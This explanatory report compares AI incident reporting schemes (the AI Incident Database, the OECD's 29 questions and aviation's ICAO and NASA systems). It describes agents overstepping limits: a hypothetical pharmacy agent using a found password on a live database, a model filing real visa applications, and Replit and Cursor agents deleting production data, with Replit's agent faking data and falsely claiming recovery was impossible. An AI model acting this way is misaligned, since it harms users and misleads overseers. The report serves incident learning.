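# What an AI incident report must contain for other organisations to learn from it

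## What is an AI incident report for?

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The writer may work for the company that built the system or for a customer who was running it, or may be a journalist or a member of the public. The readers are mostly people who were not involved in the event, such as regulators, editors of public databases, and engineers at other firms who run similar systems. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had incident reporting systems, but the practice is young in AI. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term.

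The hardest events to explain involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model's developer, the organisation that trains it, adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model behaves as wanted, rather than programming its answers line by line. No one can simply read the reason for a given answer from those numbers. A deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. One company may do both, but often a hospital, bank or shop deploys a model that someone else trained.

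An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Scaffolding is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tools and filters its outputs. Each run of an agent can leave a transcript, which records the inputs, the reasoning, the actions and the tools' outputs. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it answers or acts. It reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

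### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. This definition follows Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), written for the OECD. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Injury to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, a term that covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident.

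Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish hazards from near misses. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, such as a flaw. A situation arises when that flaw interacts with the outside world, and an event can follow only from a situation. The event is either a near miss or a harm event, and they call both "incidents".

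An invented case shows how much the wording of a report matters. A pharmacy chain runs an agent that tidies its records. One evening an employee asks it to remove duplicate prescriptions from a test copy of the database, but the test copy fails to load. The agent finds a password in a settings file, uses it to open the live database and tries to delete 400 entries, many of which are not duplicates. The database holds any large deletion until a second person approves it. An engineer sees the request and cancels it, and the next morning every patient gets the right medicine.

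Under the OECD's definition, the pharmacy's evening was a hazard, not an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, uses a broader definition that includes "an alleged harm or near harm event", as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The evening could therefore be included if the database's editors learned of it. It would very probably also count as an incident under recent guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's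 term for advanced AI.) It also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Such an event comes close to a loss of control, but may be far from injuring anyone.

A small change to the pharmacy story can move it to another category. If the agent had gone to the live database because an outsider planted an instruction in a prescription note, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat that as an instructed action, so the event would be primarily an attack. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed the same division in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, separating attacks on AI systems from harm from misuse or malfunction. The category affects what the writer has to find out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reports need more information about the attacker, and the original pharmacy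 story has no attacker.

Or suppose the engineer approved the deletion without reading it, and a diabetic patient who could not get insulin ended up in hospital. The event is now an incident by all of these definitions, and in some places the law may require a report, but the agent did the same thing in both versions. A rule that required reports only after harm would leave the first version unrecorded, even though it contains nearly everything another pharmacy would need to learn.

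Something similar has happened. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy did not load and the model found the real form on a live State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August, none of which the department processed.

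Such events probably far outnumber harmful ones, at least if AI resembles medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. Nobody has established the ratio for AI. Banking rules already treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The objection to reporting near misses is that too low a threshold swamps readers with reports of little value.

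### Alerting, counting and explaining

Existing incident report forms ask for very different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) attributes this to a lack of agreement about what a report is for. A report might flag an event that deserves investigation, supply data for finding patterns, or contain enough detail for someone to work out the causes.

One purpose of an incident report is to alert others who may be affected. If the pharmacy bought its agent from a vendor with fifty other customers, those customers need to know within hours which product and version was involved, what it did, whether it is still doing it, how to block it and whom to call. The cause can come later, though a guess is welcome if the writer labels it as one.

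Counting incidents requires less detail about each one, but every report must include the same details. A schema, the list of fields in a report or database and the kinds of answer each allows, helps keep them consistent. If the only field is an empty box, one reporter will write "the bot went rogue" and another "unauthorised write operation", and an analyst will have to decide later whether they describe the same kind of incident. A taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for labelling incidents by harm or cause, for example, defines in advance which incidents belong together. But taxonomies go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that categories based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

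Anyone counting incidents also needs a rule for what counts as one. The 20 visa applications, for example, could be one incident, two (May and August) or twenty. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question. Public databases have the same problem because news coverage often combines several related events into one unfolding story. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives this as one reason clean counts are hard to get. EU rules on computer failures in finance provide for grouping incidents that share a root cause, which is sensible but requires somebody to have found the cause already.

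An investigator trying to explain what happened at the pharmacy that evening would want the whole transcript, the employee's exact instruction, the agent's permissions, the reason the test copy failed and the history of the settings file. They would also want to know whether anyone had noticed the password in that file before. Most of this is useless for a warning and too specific for a statistic, and nobody could supply it on the first night.

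Governments and courts also use reports to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both punishment and learning are rare, because the two aims call for conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer what it knows.

### Why "wrong output" is not a cause

Suppose the pharmacy's entire report is "The AI model issued an incorrect deletion command." That is true, but it would be equally true of many events that have nothing else in common, and it describes only the last step before the near miss.

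A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. The pharmacy incident may have had several. The password to the live database was in a file that the agent could read. The instruction named the test copy but did not forbid the use of anything else. The model's training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles. A useful report would also mention the approval rule, which made the incident less likely or less severe, because another pharmacy might not have one.

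Root cause analysis means tracing an incident back to the contributing factors whose removal would prevent a repeat. There is usually more than one, so the phrase "the root cause" is a little misleading. The factors matter because each needs a different fix, often by different people. The pharmacy can move the password in an afternoon, which closes this one route. If the fault lies in training, only the developer can correct it, and every other deployer of the same model is exposed in the meantime. A reader cannot tell from "Incorrect deletion command" which of these is the case. Even a plausible list of factors needs testing. To show that the password mattered, someone should run the task again several times without it, because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

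*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for this kind of work. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the framework traces failures to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as tool access, and cognitive errors such as misinterpreting a request. Naming only a cognitive error explains little more than writing "wrong output". If the pharmacy's agent misread its instruction, investigators still need to find out what in its training or surroundings made the misreading likely.

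Sidhu and colleagues apply the same caution in their proposed reporting template. One field is for what the system did or failed to do, and its instructions tell the reporter to leave out causal explanations. Suspected contributing factors go in another field. A later reader can then reject the reporter's theory and still use the observations.

### Reading another organisation's report

Inside the pharmacy chain, a report with little detail may be enough, because it only has to point to evidence the reader already has. An engineer who reads "agent used live password" can open the logs, look at the settings file and ask a colleague who put the password there.

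An engineer at a rival chain has no logs to open and nobody to ask. She does not know what the settings file looked like, which permissions were normal, whether the test copy failed every week, or anything else the writer left out as too obvious to mention. Yet she must decide whether her own agent, perhaps with a different model and different tools, could do the same, so she needs to know the conditions of the event more than its outcome.

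The writer often lacks some of the information too. The deployer has the prompts and permissions, the developer knows what changed in the latest version of the model, and a customer may have been the first to notice something odd. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain like this. Automated monitoring does not capture all of it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the split of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

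Public databases draw on even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that they hold only what someone has published or volunteered. Much of that comes from news articles, whose writers will seldom have seen a transcript. Reporting to a government does not automatically help the rival chain either, because a regulator could hold a complete explanation that no other company ever reads. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing in slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The slides describe incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange for collective learning.

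### Why reports come in stages

Evidence about an incident arrives over weeks, but the people who need a warning cannot wait that long. The usual solution is to report in stages: an initial report soon after discovery, follow-ups during the investigation, and a final report with the causes. Wei and Heim think a duty to report in stages may suit severe AI incidents, since early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while the company investigates. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Reporting in stages meets that concern only if organisations have to provide little information by the first deadline.

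For the pharmacy, the initial report might give the product and the time, record that a person stopped the attempted deletion, and list the cause as unknown. A follow-up a week later would add the password and the failed test copy. The final report, perhaps months later, would describe what happened when engineers re-ran the task and whether the repair worked. Sidhu and colleagues would give all three reports a shared identification number, so that a reader who finds one can find the others. They would also have the writer mark entries such as dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

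Incident reports need to define dates carefully. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, the company detected it in late September and the police department heard in early October. A form with a single box for "date of incident" would leave out the two months before anyone noticed. Even an "end date" is ambiguous, because it can mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and for a patient without insulin those may be different days.

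## What do the AI Incident Database and the OECD record?

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both build their public records from news articles. Sean McGregor began work on the database in late 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which he co-founded, now runs it. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a website where software sorts the day's news. The OECD also publishes 29 questions for governments to use in their own reporting forms.

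### Reports and incidents in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database distinguishes between reports and incidents. A "report" is a source document, usually a news article, which the editors save with its full text, title, author, web address and dates. An "incident" is the editors' own short account of the event, with a number that links all the reports about it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats a lawsuit or regulator's notice that follows months later as another report, not another incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives two reasons for gathering several reports. People often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly, and a wider range of wording helps users find it in a search.

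Each incident has eight fields. Editors write a title, choose a date and describe the event in about 500 characters. They then list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the "implicated systems", meaning the products or types of technology involved. They can also add a note. "Developer" is broader here than elsewhere in this report, because it covers anyone who built or supplied the technology, including a company that built its product on someone else's model. "Deployer" covers anyone who intentionally used the system, including a fraudster.

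The editors use the word "alleged" because they do not investigate incidents. They check that a source supports the event, the harm and the AI's part in it, and they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They must not guess which company made a tool from its style or popularity. This caution leaves some developers unidentified. TIME reported that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told the magazine that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the coverage mentions Meta but not the tool the scammer used.

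The guide counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, which is narrower than the database's short definition suggests. It is a "near harm" if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The pharmacy's cancelled deletion would be hard to classify, since the approval rule was arguably a safeguard working as designed. Editors also normally exclude errors confined to testing, where a developer would hope to find most errors.

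There is no field for the model's version, its instructions, its permissions or the sequence of its actions. An editor can mention these in the description only if a source reported them. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 750 incidents in the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counts 962 incidents by May 2025, with 4,743 attached reports.

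### Labels for harm and labels for cause

Researchers can add their own taxonomies to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed one that classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen. The database's field definitions show that annotators answer detailed questions, such as whether the event affected access to health care or voting. The answers help readers compare the consequences of incidents, but they add little about why the system failed.

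The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause, and ask experts to infer it in steps. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, from press coverage. The annotator then checks which technologies earlier incidents with the same goal involved, and picks the likely technology for this one. A second search, by both goal and technology, suggests possible technical failures, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and what the model learned no longer holds.

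Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" (an educated guess), and record the passage that supports it and their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. That figure includes labels for goals, which are nearly always known. If all the goals were known, about three in five of the remaining labels were potential.

Marking guesses as guesses is a strength, and few incident forms do it. But annotators consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so a mistaken guess about one translation system can make the same guess look more plausible for the next. Someone who counts "potential" causes may therefore be counting the annotators' expectations.

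Each set of labels also covered only about a quarter of the database in 2024, when Paeth and colleagues found CSET labels on 214 incidents and Goals, Methods and Failures labels on 188.

### How the OECD chose its 29 questions

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemas: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and its incident monitor. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the schemas and added 19 more that they judged to provide essential information the ten lacked.

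Nine of the 14 candidates about basic details such as title, date and place remained after the cuts, but only four of the 25 about training data and the model did, and one of those four concerns the licence. None of the four existing schemas came from engineers investigating their own failures, so a rule that favours what the schemas share will tend to favour what outsiders can already find out.

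Seven of the criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- harm type

A reporter can complete the form without giving the date, the country or the name of the AI system. Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to fill it in, including members of the public who may not know these details. They let national authorities make more fields mandatory.

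The main question about cause is how the system relates to the incident. The reporter can tick any of six answers: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. "Contributing factor" here means that the AI played a secondary role. The example of a direct cause is a self-driving car that misreads road signals and crashes. Like "wrong output" in the pharmacy's case, this doesn't explain why the error happened.

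Four optional boxes come closer to an explanation. The reporter can tick that the incident involved the training data, the model, several AI systems interacting, or unintended or wrongful use, and then explain in a short answer with a character limit. Another optional field is for the steps to reproduce the incident, and it is probably the one of the 29 fields that an engineer would read first. Perset and colleagues say that further guidelines may be useful for collecting causes from people with privileged access, so they did not expect this form to be enough on its own.

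### How the Monitor turns news into records

The Monitor does not yet take reports from the public. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an open submission process, based on the 29 criteria, as still in development. For now, all its data comes from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

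A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the label given to the majority of them. Another model uses three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets, to write the title, summary, harm type and other entries. Finally, software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones on file, and a model determines whether to merge any of them.

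The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The software writes each summary when the event first enters the Monitor, and it adds new articles for only four days. Later coverage will probably become a separate event. This suits a system for spotting news, but a company usually takes longer than four days to explain the causes, so the most useful document about an incident may never reach its record. The AI Incident Database handles this better because its editors can attach a new report years later.

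The OECD's Monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with about 19,660 incidents and hazards listed on 5 December 2026. The two totals are not comparable, because the Monitor also counts hazards and its software groups events differently.

### The Replit deletion in both schemas

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Lemkin had put a freeze on changes to the live system. According to his posts, as Fortune (2025) reported, the agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he questioned it, the agent generated a reply stating that it had run unauthorised commands because it panicked over empty query results. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterwards and only when asked.

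The AI Incident Database records the event as *Incident 1152*, dated 18 July 2025. The entry includes five press reports, among them The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Its description covers the deletion, the freeze, the invented test results and the agent's false claim that nobody could restore the data. The entry lists the harmed parties as SaaStr, Lemkin, users of the deleted database and developers who use Replit for live systems.

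The other fields contain less information. The record lists Replit as developer and deployer, but it also lists two systems, "Replit AI agent" and "LLM-integrated code assistant", in both roles. The 2026 guide would list these only as implicated systems. No company is listed as the trainer of the underlying model. The only taxonomy on the record is one from MIT, which was applied by software. It classifies the cause as "AI", the intent as unintentional and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". The record has no Goals, Methods and Failures labels.

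The record also links to similar incidents. An editor chose one that is worth following up, in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files. Software that compares wording added three more, including one in which a security robot drove into a fountain.

The table below uses public sources to answer all 29 of the OECD's questions. Many entries come from the OECD Monitor's own record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Asterisks mark mandatory questions.

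| OECD question | Entry for the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data |
| 2. Description* | Agent deleted a live database during a freeze and invented data |
| 3. How the AI system is related* | Direct cause; operator error possible but unknown |
| 4. Submitter* | Would depend on who filed: Lemkin, Replit or an outsider |
| 5. Date of first occurrence | 18 July 2025 |
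| 6. Country | Not in either record |
| 7. Supporting material* | Press articles, Lemkin's posts |
| 8. System name and version | Replit AI agent; version unknown |
| 9. Developer or deployer | Replit; the model's developer unknown |
| 10. Severity* | Incident |
| 11. Harm type* | Economic or property; reputational |
| 12. Quantification of harm | Data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies |
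| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Monitor mentions "misuse" but not whose |
| 14. Affected stakeholders | Business |
| 15. Effects on human rights | None recorded |
| 16. OECD AI principles | Accountability, privacy, robustness, safety, transparency |
| 17. Industry | IT infrastructure and hosting; digital security |
| 18. Business function | Research and development; ICT management and security |
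| 19. Critical infrastructure | None recorded |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Not in either record |
| 21. Link to training data | Unknown |
| 22. Link to the model | Unknown |
| 23. Usage rights | Not in either record |
| 24. Several AI systems interacting | Unknown |
| 25. Task | Content generation; interaction support or chatbots |
| 26. Autonomy | Apparently high: it acted without the approval Lemkin required |
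| 27. Actions taken | Replit's chief executive apologised; any repair not in either record |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | None |
| 29. Additional information | Agent wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible |

All seven mandatory questions have an answer, or would have one once someone submitted the form. Most of the blanks are in the technical questions. Some of the completed entries are also odd. For example, the task of an agent that ran destructive commands is listed as "content generation", but the OECD's list of tasks has no obvious option for taking actions through tools.

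The two records also differ on the outcome. The OECD entry refers to "permanent data loss", whereas the AI Incident Database records that the agent's false claim delayed recovery, which implies that some recovery was possible. The OECD entry may have been written before this was reported.

With both records open, an engineer at another company still could not learn:

- which model the agent was running on, and with what settings
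- how Lemkin worded the freeze, and whether any software enforced it
- which commands the agent ran, in what order, and what it had seen just before
- why it had permission to delete live data
- whether Replit had received earlier warnings of such behaviour
- how often the agent would do the same if someone re-ran the task
- what Replit changed, and whether anyone tested the change

These gaps matter because the lesson for other companies depends on how the freeze was enforced. If it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, other companies should enforce their own freezes through permissions. If software was already enforcing it, the agent got past a technical barrier, and everyone with a similar barrier needs to know how.

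The same kind of failure occurred again in April 2026, when a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The two records do not contain enough information to establish whether the deletions shared a contributing factor. Still, anyone who had read about Replit knew nine months earlier that a coding agent could delete a live database, and that alone was a reason to check permissions and keep backups out of an agent's reach.

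### What the editors found hard

Paeth and colleagues, drawing on seven years of editing, describe several problems that better fields would not solve. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, or when the harm to children taken into care could be said to have ended. The scandal could also count as one incident or as one per family.

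Harm can also be spread so widely that nobody can identify a particular victim. In one case in the database, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result than to others. The editors include such cases but find them among the hardest to compare with others.

Repeated failures of one product can also be hard to tell apart. Paeth and colleagues contrast two incidents involving Teslas. In one, a car allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. In the other, the Autopilot system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. An editor could enter the same developer and type of system for both, yet an engineer would look for different faults. Paeth and colleagues add that reports of such events often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish them, so investigations group them together. The database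 has a category for repeats, the "variant", which requires the same system, similar causes and similar harm, so an editor has to know the cause of each incident to use it properly.

The last problem they describe is uncertainty. They distinguish information that outsiders cannot get from information that does not exist. A company may have logs that it does not publish, but it may also never have recorded the relevant inputs, or someone may have destroyed the logs. A legal duty to report would help only with what the company still has. Human judgement adds to the uncertainty, since CSET's annotators continued to disagree after several rounds of clearer definitions and examples.

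### What these databases do well

Both collections include events that no developer would report, which is the strongest argument for them. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated images and video to pose as Brad Pitt. The maker of the image tool may never have known about the fraud, and the fraudsters had no reason to report it. In another case, a man spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match. Journalists found these cases, and a system that relied on companies to report incidents would probably have missed them.

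Other organisations can also learn from many such events without knowing the model's inner workings. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy fits poorly when the technology worked as intended and a person used it to deceive. A bank that wants to prevent romance scams needs to know how the fraudsters approached the victim and moved the money, and a good newspaper article can supply that. The lack of technical detail matters far more for a case like Replit's, where the AI system itself did something its user had forbidden.

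Both collections can also be used to count incidents, within limits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the Monitor's events into 14 themes and tracks how coverage of each changes over time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* takes yearly totals from the AI Incident Database, with a warning that the true number is probably higher. These figures reflect what the press reported. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language news to be overrepresented, and they caution against using the counts to compare companies' safety without knowing how much people use each product.

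McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the AI Incident Database with helping to lay the foundations for the OECD's framework, which then prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. McGregor had also hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, because companies have the engineers and the context to understand a failure. After eight years, that had not happened on the scale McGregor wanted, partly because a company's honest account of a harm could be used against it in court.

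## What do aviation reports record, and how do other airlines learn from them?

Pilots and airlines face legal risk when they admit mistakes, and aviation reduces that risk in two ways. After an accident, a government investigator takes charge of the evidence and publishes a report meant to prevent similar accidents. Events that hurt nobody are far more common, and pilots and other aviation workers in the United States can report one confidentially to NASA, which passes on the warning without naming the person who reported it.

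### What goes into an accident report

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the international rules for accident investigations in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). An accident, broadly, is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or an aircraft goes missing or suffers major damage. A "serious incident" is an event in which an accident was highly probable, and ICAO notes that the difference between the two "lies only in the result". Governments must investigate both if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg.

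ICAO's guidance includes a test for whether an incident was serious. The investigator picks the most credible way in which the event could have become an accident, then looks at the defences that remained. The incident was serious if few or none remained, and ordinary if several would have had to fail together for an accident to happen. By analogy, the pharmacy's attempted deletion would be serious, because the only remaining defence for the live records was the need for a single engineer's approval. The test also produces a list of the safeguards that worked, which other organisations can compare with their own.

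The final report has four parts in a fixed order:

1. **Factual information.** This covers the history of the flight, the crew's training and experience, the aircraft's maintenance and known defects, the weather, the flight recorders, the wreckage, any tests, and the management of the organisations involved.
2. **Analysis.** Investigators may analyse only facts that appear in the first part.
3. **Conclusions.** These list the findings and the causes or contributing factors, including "deeper systemic" ones.
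4. **Safety recommendations.** These can include a note of safety actions already in place.

If investigators have no information under one of the factual headings, or the heading is irrelevant, they must add a note saying so. The public records of the Replit deletion have no such notes, so a reader who finds no model version there cannot tell whether it was unknown or whether nobody asked for it.

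Aviation reports also come in stages. The country where the accident happened must notify the other countries involved without waiting for complete information. For events that attract heavy public attention, ICAO recommends a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible. If it doesn't, investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Investigators can recommend urgent action at any point. An authority that receives a recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing.

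Investigators also send ICAO a short coded record for statistics. It contains entries such as the date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight and type of event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. Aviation therefore uses separate documents for compiling statistics and for explaining what happened.

### Recorders, access and blame

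Airliners carry two flight recorders. One stores data such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. Under Annex 13, investigators must arrange to read them without delay. ICAO warns in its guidance that the playback software airlines typically use is not good enough for an investigation.

The lead investigator has a right to "unhampered access" to the wreckage, the recorders and air traffic records. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes. The manufacturer takes part through its government, which can appoint a representative, with advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. They can examine the evidence and comment on the draft report, so investigators can draw on the manufacturer's knowledge of the aircraft while staying in charge of the investigation.

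The "sole objective" of an investigation under Annex 13 is prevention, and governments must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings over blame. Annex 13 gives special protection to certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details and investigators' opinions. A government may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. A court can use one only if the authority is also satisfied that an important disputed fact cannot be settled without it. Investigators do not name the people involved, and governments must not release cockpit audio to the public.

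Investigators can still include a protected record in the final report, which is public, if they need it for the analysis. ICAO only recommends that governments consider preventing the report, or its analysis and conclusions, from being used to assign blame. The facts may therefore still be used in a lawsuit, even if the airline cooperated with the investigation.

### The warning that stayed inside one airline

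On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop and everyone on board died.

Investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake as the TWA crew on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. A report to them could have been very short, because a TWA pilot only needed to know which approach it was, which instruction was easy to misread and where it was safe to descend. It could have been sent before anyone had explained why the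 first crew misread the instruction.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. The following year it brought in NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the programme. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA as saying that it did this because its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

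### From a pilot's report to an alert

The ASRS form begins with an identification strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Boxes below it cover details such as the reporter's job and experience, the aircraft, the phase of flight, the weather and the location. Most of the useful detail is in the free narrative. The prompts for it cover how the problem arose, how it was discovered, what contributed to it and what the crew did about it. They also cover the reporter's perceptions and decisions, which a flight recorder cannot capture.

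Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and select some for full analysis, coding the details with a taxonomy. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify anything ambiguous, but must do so before NASA removes the identifying details, returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. After that, nobody can get the reporter's name from NASA or ask the reporter further questions.

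The strip matters because it helps the reporter claim limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

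Excluding accidents keeps the scheme from shielding people in the worst cases. The deadline encourages people to write while they still remember the details.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it, but cannot order a repair. It sends urgent matters as Alert Bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. In one 2023 case, a report led the FAA to discover that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction. In another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

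By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. Reports that do not lead to an alert can still reach other airlines through a searchable public database and a monthly newsletter, which is read over 1.5 million times a year. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, so readers should check a report's claims before relying on them.

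### What the Lion Air captain left out

On 28 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted but misaligned sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air. Its false readings set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the shaking lasted about 96 minutes. They also triggered MCAS, Boeing software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain regained control by cutting power to the motor that MCAS was using, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

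According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain then listed three problems in the maintenance log. These were an airspeed disagreement, an altitude disagreement and a warning light for a difference in pressure. He left out the stick shaker, the uncommanded nose-down movements and the switches he had used to stop them. He also put the switches back to normal after landing, which removed a physical clue.

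According to KNKT, the captain did not report the stick shaker separately because he thought the airspeed problem had caused it. His belief about the cause thus affected which symptoms he reported to the engineer. Sidhu and colleagues' template has separate fields for observations and suspected causes, but it would guard against this only if the observations field prompted reporters to list every warning and every emergency action.

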